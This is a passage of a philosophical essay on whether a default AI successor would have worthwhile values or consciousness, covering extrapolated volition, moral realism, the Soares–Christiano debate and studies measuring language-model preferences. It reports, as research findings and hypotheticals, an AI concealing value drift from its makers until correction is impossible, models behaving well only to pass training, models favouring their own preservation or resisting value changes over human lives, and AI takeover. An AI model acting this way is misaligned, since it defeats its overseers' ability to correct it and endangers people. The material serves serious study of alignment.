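A person can't work out what would count as wisdom by asking what she would think if she were wiser, because she needs some idea of wisdom to begin with. Similarly, Yudkowsky points out, you can't define the made-up word "flongy" by asking what definition you would choose if you were flongier. He proposes starting with plainer improvements, such as knowing more, and letting the improved person define wisdom for the next round of improvements.

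That avoids the circle, but somebody still has to choose the first improvements. A monk might say that silence improves judgment more than speed does, and a philosopher might favour simple principles over intuitions more than her neighbour would. These choices are partly value judgments. Yudkowsky admits that even well-meaning programmers who base an AI on all humanity will affect the result by how they do it. Different starting definitions might lead to different stable results, which he would accept as long as each was a nice place to live. This is reasonable if everyone agrees about what is nice, but reflection was supposed to help settle that question.

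Somebody also has to choose whose wishes count. Yudkowsky would start with the humans now alive and let their extrapolated wishes determine whether chimpanzees get a say in the next round. He would start with a collective decision because it can later give individuals complete independence, while starting with complete independence could never be reversed. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes the chimpanzees' inclusion depend on human goodwill.

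Our nature might not be good enough. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that only 20% of people would be nice after reflection. The other 80% might let anyone with enough computing power create and torture innocent beings, since this wouldn't harm any of the voters. He calls this "a real possibility", but he refuses to build in a list of rights to prevent it, because he would expect to get at least three out of ten wrong. He relies instead on safeguards such as the Last Judge.

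If moral progress means whatever humanity would endorse on reflection, this vote would be progress. Someone who thinks it would be an atrocity must be using another standard, perhaps her own reflective values or moral truth.

### Other people as paperclip maximisers

*An even deeper atheism* (Carlsmith, 2024) describes a problem with relying on one's own reflective values. According to the fragility argument, a powerful agent with slightly wrong values would ruin the future. Other people's values differ slightly from yours, so perhaps you should fear a future under their control for the same reason you fear a paperclip maximiser.

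Two sets of values can agree about familiar cases because people formed both by thinking about those cases. But a very powerful agent with one of these sets would search a much larger range of possibilities for whatever best satisfies its values, and might find something that the other set ranks no higher than a random arrangement of matter. For example, classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, that dentists should use anaesthetics. But given control of the galaxies, classical utilitarians would fill them with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer them empty.

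Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept the endless repetition that Yudkowsky dreads, or a life of pleasure inside a machine that cuts them off from reality. If they would still accept this after reflection, they are in effect paperclip maximisers by Yudkowsky's standards.

A natural reply is that humans share bodies, genes and ways of growing up, so they would end up with similar values. Carlsmith doesn't deny this, but calls it a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended" hypothesis. He also points out that the usual explanations of why an AI's values would go astray seem to fit people too. Yudkowsky says that reality "hits back" at a mind that makes wrong predictions but not at one with wrong values, which is also true of humans. Soares expects the first AIs to be messy minds whose final aims depend on how they happen to resolve their internal conflicts, as some people's aims do.

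Taken to its limit, this line of thought leads someone to distrust even her own future self, because reading a book or falling in love might change her values. The only safe ruler would be herself as she is now. Carlsmith calls this a deeper atheism because it extends Yudkowsky's distrust of the universe to look after us into a distrust of everybody else. He doesn't hold this view, and thinks a great many humans would make a much better future than paperclips. He presents it as a warning about where some common assumptions lead if nobody qualifies them.

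In *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, a comment thread on Carlsmith's essay, one reader objected that if sharing the world with powerful beings who have other values were bad for us, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too. Yet we seem to gain from the inventions and trade that more people bring. Another reader answered that most people care about one another to some extent and want many of the same things, such as oxygen in the atmosphere, whereas Carlsmith was imagining one person who controls the whole universe. This answer seems right, so Carlsmith's argument counts mainly against giving anyone sole control.

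### Whether Soares can stop at human values

Soares can fear misaligned AI without fearing other humans in the same way. He gives random aliens fairly hopeful odds, so he doesn't think every difference in values is fatal. He can say that another person's reflective values are probably much closer to his than an alien's are, and an alien's closer than an AI's. This ranking is plausible if evolution explains much of what he values. But it depends on degrees of similarity, so it doesn't place every human closer to him than every AI. Some humans might remain cruel however long they reflected, and some AIs' values might turn out closer to his than those humans' are.

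Soares's near-certainty that aligned AI would achieve at least 95% of the future's potential is harder to defend. If humanity divided into 100 groups after reflection, and each cared only about how many galaxies served its own ideal, an equal division would give each group 1% of what it wanted. For everyone to get 95%, the groups would have to agree almost completely, or want such different things that they could trade, as in Bentham's Bulldog's bargain over the nearby and distant galaxies. Soares might instead measure the 95% by humanity's shared standard, but then someone whose own ideal lost out could judge that future far from the best.

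Yudkowsky also argues from fairness for aiming at human values in general. He asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were about to build a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. They wouldn't agree to implement his values, and he wouldn't want them to implement theirs. The best advice that both sides could follow is to distrust their present opinions and include everybody in the extrapolation, so he concludes that he should do the same. This reasoning works even if humans would never fully agree, because it concerns how to treat people whose values differ from ours.

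However, a reason of this kind doesn't obviously apply only to humans. Aliens could give us the same advice, and so could the AIs that Carlsmith would include. Soares could reply that humans who reflect well will care about aliens and AIs anyway, which is his view of cosmopolitan value. That reply is enough if most people are like him, but if Yudkowsky's selfish 80% is closer to the truth, the other beings would need a say of their own.

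Soares has good reasons to choose human values as a practical target, because they are probably close to his own and choosing them is fairer than imposing his. But these aren't reasons to think that nothing else could be good enough.

### Why moral truth might not help

Moral realists can say more simply that the selfish 80% would be wrong. On this view, a change in values is progress if it brings people closer to the moral truth, whether or not anyone approves. This standard can't be reduced to any set of preferences, even those people would hold after reflection.

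Realism can also make default AI look safer than it is, because people may assume that a superintelligence would discover the moral truth and then act on it. People make similar assumptions about humans. Forethought found that a surprising number of readers of early drafts thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is valuable and bringing it about.

Moral progress requires at least three things: there must be a moral truth, whoever rules must find it, and they must care enough to act on it. If the chances of these are, say, 50%, 90% and 10%, the chance of all three is 4.5%. Greater intelligence should help mostly with finding the truth.

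Philosophers disagree about whether believing an act is wrong must make someone less inclined to do it. Externalists think it need not. If they are right, a superintelligence might know all of ethics and have no motivation to follow it. Internalists think a sincere moral belief always brings some motivation, but that motivation might be weak. A mind might also avoid learning anything that would change its aims. If an AI wanted paperclips and foresaw that studying ethics would make it want fewer of them, it would have a reason not to study ethics.

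Forethought expects people to have similar trouble. The moral truth might seem bizarre to us even if someone explained it well, just as the importance of online privacy would seem bizarre to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. Most people also don't act as if they are keen to find out they are wrong. For example, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present even if you suspected that, after countless years of reflection, you could no longer justify spending more on it than on a stranger's needs.

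Greater wealth might make people more generous, since they eventually run out of useful things to buy for themselves. But Forethought's figures are less encouraging than Ryan Greenblatt's claim about how much the richest people give. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that return. Greenblatt could still be right if the rich give late in life or in their wills, but annual giving is weak evidence that wealth alone makes people mostly altruistic.

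Even if there is no moral truth, people who start with similar views can converge. Forethought doubts that they would converge closely enough. Two people who had both become classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. They would choose from a vast range of possible experiences, most of which nobody has ever had, with no moral truth to make one answer correct.

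Forethought therefore thinks that most people are unlikely to end up both holding the right view and acting on it, whether or not moral realism is true. If a nearly ideal future does come about, it expects the most likely route to be a minority finding the right view and trading with everyone else. William MacAskill, who once put the expected value of the future at less than 1% of what it might be if humanity survives, now says 5% to 10%. These doubts rely heavily on the claim that only a narrow range of futures would be nearly as good as possible. They would be weaker if, for example, the second-best experience were almost as good as the best, because utilitarians could then disagree about details without losing much value.

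### What past progress is evidence of

Forethought grants that prevailing views on subjects such as slavery, democracy and women's rights have improved, but cautions against concluding that something draws human values towards the truth. Our values came from the history we are judging, so we would probably approve of it whatever had happened. Liberal values may also have spread because the countries that held them won wars, because those values suited industrial economies, or because countries that traded with one another had reasons to conform. None of these explanations would lead us to expect more progress in a world where human labour has no economic value.

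The cause of a change in values and its merit are separate questions, as abolition shows. Many countries gave up the slave trade and slavery because Britain pressured them, not because their rulers had thought carefully about them. People would still very probably endorse the change on reflection. But because these countries didn't each discover a moral truth independently, the spread of abolition is weaker evidence of moral convergence than it looks.

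The record is also more mixed than people tend to remember. Factory farming didn't exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. Forethought notes that many victims of past injustice helped to end it by protesting, striking and persuading others, which chickens can't do. The same could be true of digital minds if companies designed them never to complain. Robin Hanson's argument that most past changes turned out well is less reassuring about successors than it might be, because the successors who most need moral progress may be unable to ask for it.

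### Explaining our values away

A realist also has to explain why we should trust our moral beliefs. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, ask you to imagine discovering that you believe baobab trees are native to Australia only because someone gave you a pill that causes the belief. The belief might be true by luck, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to moral beliefs.

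1. Natural selection strongly influenced our values.
2. It favoured values that helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not they were true.
3. So we have no good reason to think that our values match the moral truth.

The argument is very controversial, and some philosophers reply that it would discredit too many other beliefs as well. According to *Can rational reflection save moral knowledge from debunking*, even its defenders accept that natural selection doesn't favour moral beliefs directly, only predispositions to form them. That leaves some room for reasoning to correct what evolution gave us, although we reason with evolved brains too.

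Some philosophers try to avoid the problem by holding that moral facts depend on our attitudes, for example on what we would conclude after some kind of reflection. Dale and Saad think this may not avoid it. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would drop the belief if she learned how it evolved. If moral facts are what she would accept with full information, the evolutionary evidence counts against her belief even though no independent moral truth exists. Debunking arguments can therefore apply to views that base morality on reflective endorsement as well as to moral realism.

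Arguments that discredit a value by pointing to its origins could support cosmopolitan value if used selectively. One philosopher argues that our tendency to favour our own species comes from tribal instincts and deserves no trust. But a reader who accepts this might also discard her special concern for friends and family, which could have similar origins. It is hard to say where she should stop, or whether she would be making progress or losing something important.

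An AI might face the same choice with much more power. Dale and Saad point out that if an AI first encountered debunking arguments after its release, it might abandon values that it had reliably followed in training. It would also know that humans, who are imperfect reasoners produced by natural selection, had shaped its values. If the AI saw that its makers would correct any change, it might hide the change until they could no longer reverse it. Trying to keep such arguments from a highly capable AI would probably fail, because it could reconstruct them or find them on the internet.

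They recommend that AIs err towards changing their values too little, because people may be able to correct an AI that wrongly keeps an old value but may never get the chance to correct a powerful one that wrongly adopts a new value. One safeguard would be to give power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. As a test, they suggest using three copies of GPT-4, trained to reason as a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral rules and a defender of common sense. Researchers would give them fabricated evidence that the belief that early death is bad comes only from evolution, then ask them to vote on killing a person in return for a slightly larger budget, with all three needing to agree before the parliament could act. The person would be imaginary, though the AIs wouldn't know it.

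This might well prevent a sudden disaster. But the same caution would slow good changes, and a parliament that needed unanimity in 1800 would probably have kept slavery as long as one member defended it. Dale and Saad say their approach suits cases where temporary inaction is safer than action, but inaction is not safer for people already suffering under a bad rule.

### The cosmic host

Nick Bostrom suggests a standard that lies outside humanity but need not be a moral truth independent of everyone's attitudes. In his 2024 paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, he argues that there may well be a "cosmic host", beings whose preferences or agreements dominate on the largest scale. They might be advanced alien civilisations, or whoever runs the simulation if we live in one. He thinks we may have moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that respects their norms, and that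 insisting on human norms at any cost could be arrogant.

The humility is attractive, but powerful beings can agree on bad rules. Nineteenth-century European empires had norms for dealing with one another that did little for the people they ruled. A cosmopolitan would welcome a host that protected weak newcomers, but a host that only kept the peace among the strong might let a paperclip maximiser do as it liked within its own borders. The maximiser would have a prudent reason to accept those rules.

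We also don't know whether a host exists or what its norms are. We could try to work them out by asking what rules many different civilisations would accept, much as Yudkowsky asks what advice he and his enemies could both follow. But we would have to start from human ideas about what is reasonable, and different people might reach different conclusions about the host.

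## What a default AI successor would want, and whether it would feel anything

Soares forecasts that default AI would leave a wasteland because he expects that it would want little that anyone else has reason to value and would probably feel nothing. Either of these factual claims could be false even if he is right about cosmopolitan value and moral progress.

### How evolution and training shape aims

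Soares ranks default AI below a random alien species because of how each would get its aims, not because of what each is made of.

Natural selection favours whatever survives and multiplies, but it gave our ancestors desires for food, sex, status and company rather than a single desire to spread their genes. Those desires tended to produce surviving children in the conditions of the time. Soares describes them as "shatterings" of evolution's one criterion, fitness. An alien species would have different desires, but it too would have had to survive and reproduce, so he expects us to recognise at least some of what it cares about.

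Developers train an AI by a different process, called gradient descent. They start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, give it a task and measure how far its output falls short. They then change each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the result, and repeat this an enormous number of times. The network has to do well at tasks that people chose because they seemed to require intelligence, rather than survive winters or raise young. Soares therefore expects the drives that form under this pressure to overlap much less with ours.

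He also argues that humans came to care about strangers because our ancestors' success depended on people outside their families. They couldn't calculate exactly what each favour would bring, so a general goodwill served them well. In his account, technology then advanced too fast for natural selection to narrow that goodwill again. A trained AI, by contrast, might be able to calculate the return on every favour, and its developers can keep training it after it becomes clever.

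Christiano found this last difference the most persuasive part of the case against AI kindness. But he pointed out that further training removes kindness only if kindness puts the AI at a disadvantage during training. If people reward a system for treating them well, more training should strengthen that behaviour, though the system may be behaving well for the wrong reasons.

Developers could try to imitate evolution by putting many AIs together and rewarding the ones that multiply. Soares thinks this would achieve almost nothing, because AIs are designed very differently from animals and the artificial environment would differ from the natural one in many important ways. One reader of his 2023 post was more hopeful, suggesting that training AIs in groups that reward cooperation might make them care about others for their own sake. But that care might extend only to their fellow AIs, just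 as bees cooperate extremely well within a hive without caring about anyone outside it.

Soares thinks that evolved aliens tend to do better than paperclip maximisers, but this is a guess from a single example, and he accepts that he could easily be wrong.

### What a model might inherit from human writing

The comparison with evolution also leaves out the human writing that language models learn from, and the later training in which developers reward helpful and harmless answers. One participant in a later discussion concluded that an AI built on such a model would by default be about as kind as humans, which is close to Barnett's expectation. Aliens have had neither kind of training, so this argument could reverse Soares's ranking and put default AI closer to us than a random alien species.

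But human writing contains cruelty as well as kindness, and a model that predicts it well must be able to continue a torturer's speech as convincingly as a nurse's. Another participant noted that humanity produced both Gandhi and Hitler, so an AI with the full human range of values could end up almost anywhere between them. Much depends on which character later training selects, and how firmly. If developers devote a growing share of that training to tasks such as winning contracts or breaking into computers, less of the AI's final character may come from human writing.

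Several people traced the disagreement between Soares and Christiano to different views of how training fails. Christiano leans towards the view that an AI would learn a slightly distorted version of what people wanted, in which case it could still care a good deal about humans. Soares leans towards the view that it would acquire an unrelated aim and behave well only because good behaviour gets it through training, in which case it might hardly care about humans at all.

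### Whether an AI would care slightly about people

In the comments on the 2023 post, Christiano disputed the prediction that an AI would care so little about people that it would kill them all for their atoms. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, but he thought there was no basis for near-certainty.

He starts from the fact that humans care a little about creatures too weak to demand anything. Some people want cows to get what cows want, which is different from enjoying the sight of cows in a field. He thinks humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to protecting the preferences of weak creatures. If the one intelligent species we know has this concern, we shouldn't be nearly certain that an AI will have none of it.

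Yudkowsky argued that human kindness depends on a long list of accidents, such as the need to trade favours, the use of empathy to predict other people, and the history of religion. Christiano replied that a long list supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose ten independent factors each have an even chance of favouring kindness in a given species. If each adds a little, about 62% of species will have at least five and be moderately kind, but if kindness requires all ten, only one in 1,024 will be kind. Christiano thought each factor on Yudkowsky's list seemed to add some kindness without the others, and that similar lists could be made for AI, which learns to imitate people known for being kind.

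Soares answered that there are many ways to care about the preferences of the weak, and most of them would go badly for us. An AI might grant people's wishes and let them ruin themselves. He asked whether an AI that tried to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up. He doubted that even humans have the concern Christiano describes. He guessed that if we met a young alien species, we would be tempted to teach it the meaning of friendship, and wouldn't simply give it what it asked for.

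Christiano thought this made decency sound much harder than it is. He argued that if you try to help some creatures and they hate the help, you can try something else or leave them alone. He seems right about survival, since an AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to see that people don't want to be killed. Soares's worry applies better to what happens to people who survive, because an AI could change them step by step, with their consent each time, into something they would have refused to become at the start. The exchange moved Soares somewhat towards expecting this outcome instead of extinction.

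Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, doubted that slight kindness would survive reflection. He thought an AI that considered its values carefully might see no reason to favour the weak creatures that happen to exist over better ones it could create. Similarly, another commenter wished chickens well and loathed factory farming, but said he wouldn't miss them if the future had none. Christiano didn't believe that humans would lose 99% of their concern for existing creatures if they thought for longer. Someone else argued that a kind AI would avoid any reflection it foresaw ending in horror. Habryka replied that the result would horrify us but seem reasonable to the AI.

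One commenter asked why an AI that inherited a little kindness towards the weak wouldn't also inherit a little spite or love of power, and said he might prefer death to finding out. Humans spend some money on protecting animals, but far more on raising them for food. Christiano accepted that an AI might want things for humans that we wouldn't want for ourselves, and denied only that it would be indifferent to us.

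How kind an AI must be for people to survive depends on how much it controls when it has to give up resources for them. The Earth receives a little under half a billionth of the sun's light, so an AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources could leave us our sunlight even if it had only the solar system. An AI willing to give up only a trillionth couldn't do so at that stage, although it might store people's brains as data and run them later, which Soares thinks most people would regard as dying. If many AIs were fighting for resources, those that gave up nothing for humans would have a slight advantage, and the kindness might disappear before any of them could make a lasting agreement.

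Suppose the kindness lasts, and the AI controls 10²⁰ stars (an illustrative figure) and gives humanity a trillionth of them. That is 100 million stars, or one for every 80 people now alive, and those people could have wonderful lives. But if the AI put nothing of value around the other stars, and value is proportional to the resources used well, the future would contain a trillionth of the value it could have. Christiano could therefore be right that an AI would spare humanity, and Soares could still be right about nearly all of the universe. Avoiding the wasteland requires an AI whose main aims are good, not just one with a minor concern for its makers.

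### Measuring what models prefer

Researchers have begun to measure the preferences of existing models directly. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The model had to reply with "A" or "B" to show which it preferred. The researchers asked each question in both orders and then fitted a score to every outcome. If outcome x has an average score μ(x) and a spread σ(x), the probability that the model prefers x to y is

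P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ converts the gap between the scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap equal to the square root gives about 84%. If the scores predict choices that the researchers left out of the fitting, the model's preferences fit together fairly well.

Utility scores fitted the preferences of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were cyclic, meaning the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. The most capable models also picked their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time when answering freely, for example when asked which painting they would save from a fire. More capable models had more similar preferences, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is because their training data overlaps.

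That suspicion fits the view that models inherit their concerns from us, though the concerns they inherited weren't always attractive. To compare lives, the researchers fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the score for saving N people from each country. If two countries have the same a, one life in the first is worth e^((b₁ − b₂)/a) lives in the second. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Because the formula is exponential, a modest gap in scores can produce a large ratio. With a = 1, a gap of 2.3 gives a ratio of about ten to one.

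Having to choose may have produced some of this inequality. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared two rating scales for the same kind of question. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o seemed to rank nationalities. With a fifth, neutral point, it consistently valued lives equally. A person who has to pick one of two identical coins may always take the left one without thinking it is worth more. However, Mazeika and colleagues had noted that a model may deny favouring any country when asked outright, so the neutral answers could be polite ones it learned in training. The experiment shows that the ranking depends on the format, but not which format better predicts what the model would do if it had to allocate medicine.

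Context matters even more than format. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated the original study on a smaller scale, with five models and 50 outcomes. They asked each question on its own and as part of a task, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models' overall ranking of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, and outcomes concerning human life and the model's own preservation were among the least stable.

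Trhlik and colleagues also divided one outcome's score by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, this ratio was 2.47 times as large in one setting as in another. They call the ratio an exchange rate, but it compares scores, whereas the ten-to-one figure for GPT-4o compares numbers of lives. The ratio can become huge when the denominator is close to zero, so the median is more informative than the extreme cases. The monetary value of a life, measured in the same way, nearly doubled between settings.

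It is hard to tell whether the models' values changed or only their predictions of what the user wanted, and Trhlik and colleagues leave this open. A speechwriter can write a fierce speech for one client and a gentle one for another without changing her own views. But if a model is always writing for some client, it may have no settled view of its own.

### More of a good thing

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used a more demanding test of coherence. If you prefer a holiday to a bicycle, you should normally prefer a better holiday to the same bicycle. The researchers took 100 outcomes from the original list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. A model passed a comparison if its chance of choosing the outcome never fell as the outcome improved.

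Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5%. When shown two versions of the same outcome side by side, though, the models almost always picked the better one, so they could generally identify it but didn't apply that judgment consistently elsewhere. They did best on outcomes about life and species and worst on personal freedom and religion, where people disagree more. Larger models didn't reliably do better, but time to reason improved results, at least in the GPT-5.4 family.

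| Model | Pass rate without reasoning | Pass rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

A model fails the test if its rate falls from 50% to 48% at a single step, even if it otherwise follows the right order, but passes if it chooses the holiday every time, however good or bad the holiday is. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but the smallest share of comparisons with a statistically clear upward trend, 58%. Some of its apparent coherence may therefore come from ignoring the differences between versions. The results still count against the claim that larger models automatically acquire a precise and consistent set of values, but they are compatible with the looser claim that models have real tendencies that point mostly in one direction.

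### Humans against other minds

Some of these experiments made models weigh humans against AIs. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of some other AIs above that of certain people. Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their values, although they were strongly averse to gaining power by force.

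Later results make it hard to treat this as a fixed trait. Claude Sonnet 4.6's priorities changed with the setting, which would make it hard to rely on. When it was writing a school essay, in six of seven world regions it ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one human death. It did so in two regions when writing a video script, and in none in the other settings that Trhlik and colleagues tried.

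In early 2026 a researcher interested in Bostrom's "cosmic host" of advanced civilisations gave models 30 moral dilemmas that AI had adapted from science fiction, fantasy and indigenous stories. In these dilemmas, human welfare could conflict with reducing suffering or with the host's supposed norms. GPT-5.1 generally chose to reduce suffering, and Claude Opus 4.5 to protect humans. Gemini 3 Pro was the most willing to follow the host's norms when it was instructed to treat the host as 90% likely to exist. The results are preliminary, and the models may have recognised some of the stories.

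A cosmopolitan has no simple way to score such tests. She would worry about an AI that put its own comfort above a human life, but an AI that put any human interest above the interests of every other mind would also fail her standard.

### From present models to a superintelligence

These experiments give some reason to doubt that a default AI's aims would have almost nothing to do with ours. The most stable preferences researchers have found are ones most people share, such as preferring saving a life to receiving money, and receiving money to being in debt. Soares made his estimates in 2022, before any of these studies.

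But a superintelligence with terrible aims might give the same answers, because it could predict what people want to hear. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of expressing humane preferences if its successors would act on them, and an 80% chance if they wouldn't. Someone who was 50% confident that the successors would act on such preferences should become only about 53% confident after seeing the model express them. The evidence would be stronger if researchers could observe models making sacrifices when the models had no sign that anyone was watching, or could read the models' aims from their inner workings. Mazeika and colleagues took a step towards reading aims this way by using a model's internal activity to predict outcomes' scores, though that activity might represent what a good assistant would say.

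A superintelligence would also have options that no questionnaire includes. A preference for a cured patient over a dead one reveals little about what it would do with a galaxy. If present models' values vary with the task, a more capable system that tried to make those values consistent would have to decide which ones to keep. The gains from reasoning in GPT-5.4 suggest that more thought may produce more settled values, but bad values can be equally settled.

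### Optimisation without experience

Soares is about 90% confident that if someone produced hundreds of random, unrelated superintelligences, fewer than 1% would be conscious. He holds a view of consciousness on which almost no such AI would have it, and the remaining 10% or so is his doubt about that view, not a separate chance for each AI. Assuming they would all be conscious if he is wrong, the overall probability that any one of them is conscious is at most 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1, or about 11%. He says he could see more good futures coming from misaligned AI if consciousness turned out to be very common.

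To show that great power over the world doesn't require experience, he describes a machine based on what Yudkowsky calls an outcome pump.

1. The machine performs a random sequence of actions.
2. It checks whether a chosen outcome, such as a universe full of paperclips, has occurred.
3. If it hasn't, the machine resets time and tries another random sequence.

To anyone watching, the final run would look like brilliant planning. The machine would happen to build spacecraft and factories and to defend them, because any run in which somebody destroyed the factories would be followed by another. Yet the machine never plans or learns anything, and few people would suppose that it feels anything.

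The time machine example shows that steering the world towards a goal doesn't logically require experience. It is weaker evidence about machines that people could build, because those machines can't reset time. There are about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ ways to type 100 characters on a keyboard with 30 keys, so blind trial and error has almost no chance of producing even a short letter. A real superintelligence would need memory, attention and a model of itself, or something that served the same functions. The example doesn't rule out that consciousness comes with these.

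Another reason Soares doubts that such an AI would feel anything is that he thinks human consciousness depends on accidents of history, including at least one clumsy mental shortcut that a system trained only to be clever would be unlikely to share. He compares this shortcut to a habit of silently saying "I sneezed" after every sneeze. Even if all your friends had the habit, a dog's sneeze would be poor evidence that the dog had it too, because the reasons animals sneeze don't explain the silent remark. Similarly, an AI might notice and avoid damage without the further process that makes damage hurt in humans.

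The analogy is a good warning against inferring experience from behaviour. It doesn't support a figure as high as 90%, because Soares doesn't set out the theory of consciousness that the figure depends on. He does argue that something that affects our thought and speech in so many ways is unlikely to be simple. But a complicated thing can still be common if it is useful enough, as with eyes, which have evolved many times.

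### Looking for signs of consciousness

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its role. Pain, for example, is whatever state is caused by damage and makes someone wince, complain and avoid the cause. On this view, it doesn't matter what material the state occurs in. If surgeons replaced your neurons one at a time with chips that did exactly the same job, you would still behave normally and insist that you could taste coffee, and it is hard to say which chip would make the taste vanish. Someone who thinks that consciousness requires living cells has to say that the taste would vanish or fade anyway.

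Functionalism doesn't imply that a superintelligence would be conscious, since the AI might achieve the same results as a conscious mind with a very different organisation. Soares hopes for sentient minds in silicon, and seems to disagree with optimistic functionalists mainly about how many efficient minds would be organised in a way that makes them conscious.

A language model's own statements can't settle whether it feels anything, because it learned to talk about feelings from people who have them. Some researchers look instead at how a system works. They take several scientific theories of consciousness, list the features important to each, and check which ones the system has. These features include feedback between stages of processing, a model of the system's own attention, and representations of its own mental states.

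Global workspace theory, for example, holds that many specialised processes in the brain work at the same time without our awareness. We are conscious only of the few items at a time that enter a shared workspace, where memory, speech and planning can all use them. Researchers could look inside a language model for a small set of representations that many other processes can use and that the model can report. If the theory is correct and training for performance alone had produced such a workspace, that would count against Soares's claim that consciousness depends on accidents of our evolution. But finding the workspace couldn't show that the theory is correct. An office noticeboard also makes a few items available to everyone, and nobody thinks this makes the office conscious, so making information widely available may not be enough for consciousness.

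Any such assessment depends heavily on how much one trusts each theory. Suppose somebody gives a 30% chance to a theory on which a certain AI is conscious, 30% to the view that only living things are conscious, and 40% to other theories on which the chance is one in ten. She should put the probability that the AI is conscious at 0.3 + 0 + 0.04, or 34%. A colleague who knew the same facts about the AI but gave the first theory 5% and the view about living things 55% would get 9%. Both would have trouble defending Soares's confidence, and a future superintelligence might have a different design from the system they examined.

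### Whether an unconscious civilisation could have worth

A lack of experience would make a default AI future worthless only if worth requires experience, and Soares leaves open whether it does. He imagines humans trading with a race of crystals that have no feelings. The crystals have a remarkable history and a very strange culture, and make fascinating conversation partners. He thinks a universe shared with them would plausibly be better than one in which we never met any aliens.

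The example mixes two kinds of value, because the humans in it enjoy the conversation. We can separate them by supposing that the humans die out and the crystals carry on. The crystals still write histories, argue about them and tell jokes, but they enjoy none of it. A total utilitarian who counts only felt welfare would find this universe no better than an empty one, and Erler, given his doubts about life as a sleepwalker, would probably rate it little higher.

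The two main ways to disagree are to hold that knowledge, achievement or a rich culture is good in itself, even if nobody experiences it, or that a being matters if it has aims that can succeed or fail. On the second view, it is bad for a crystal when a rival destroys its life's work, even though the crystal feels no grief. Soares suspects that words such as "feelings" and "experiences" may not correctly separate beings that matter morally from everything else, and he thinks it would be a mistake to fix that boundary permanently while we understand minds so poorly.

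The second view has the awkward consequence that a galaxy of paperclips would count as at least one success, since a paperclip maximiser also has an aim. A defender of the crystals can reply that the crystals have many different aims, which respond to one another and change as their culture develops.

The possibility that unconscious civilisations have worth is therefore a stronger reason to value Soares's aliens than to value default AI as he imagines it. The puppets in his parable had no projects of their own. If a default AI instead left behind a society of minds that argued, traded and made things for one another, Soares would have to reconsider his forecast, even if none of those minds felt anything.

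## What a human future without superintelligence would be worth

If default AI would probably leave a wasteland, one response is to never build superintelligence. How good that response is depends on what humans could achieve without superintelligence. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, Soares calls permanent refusal a catastrophically bad idea, although he is fairly optimistic about humans left to themselves.

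He doesn't think his unassisted scenario could happen, so he imagines that we live in a simulation and that whoever runs it keeps blocking advanced AI and radical improvements to human intelligence. Without this device, he would assume that a society that had never built superintelligence was a permanent dictatorship.

### What humans could do by themselves

If humans keep control of the part of the universe they can reach, Soares's odds, from Strong Utopia down to Weak Dystopia, are 10:50:2:5:5:1. The chance of a Weak Utopia or better is therefore 60/73, or about 82%.

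This optimism depends on dissenters being free to leave. When an old society decays under bureaucracy, "pilgrims" can settle elsewhere and try another way of living. If each new settlement had a one in five chance of finding a good system, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The successful settlement could then spread to many more stars. Soares also expects the worst societies to spread least, because suppressing debate tends to cripple science too. Without the freedom to leave, he sees a big chance that humanity would fall into a terrible arrangement and never get out.

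Soares admits that he doesn't know what would happen in the places the pilgrims left behind. His scenario also lets people go wherever they like under a permanent ban on superintelligence, because the simulator enforces the ban. A real government would have to weaken either the ban or that freedom, since pilgrims beyond the reach of its inspectors could build a superintelligence. So 82% is probably too high for permanent abstention in practice.

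Soares also gives odds of 4 to 1 that aliens, or an AI that aliens built, would eventually overpower unassisted humans. He infers from how early humans appeared that such aliens probably exist. If intelligent life is common, ambitious civilisations soon claim all the resources, so any new species must arise early, whereas if it is very rare, a species like ours could arise at almost any time. Humans seem to have arisen early, perhaps within about a billion years of when life first became possible, and he treats this as weak to moderate evidence that intelligent life is common. He expects the nearest aliens to be more than 100 million light-years away, so the danger lies in the very distant future.

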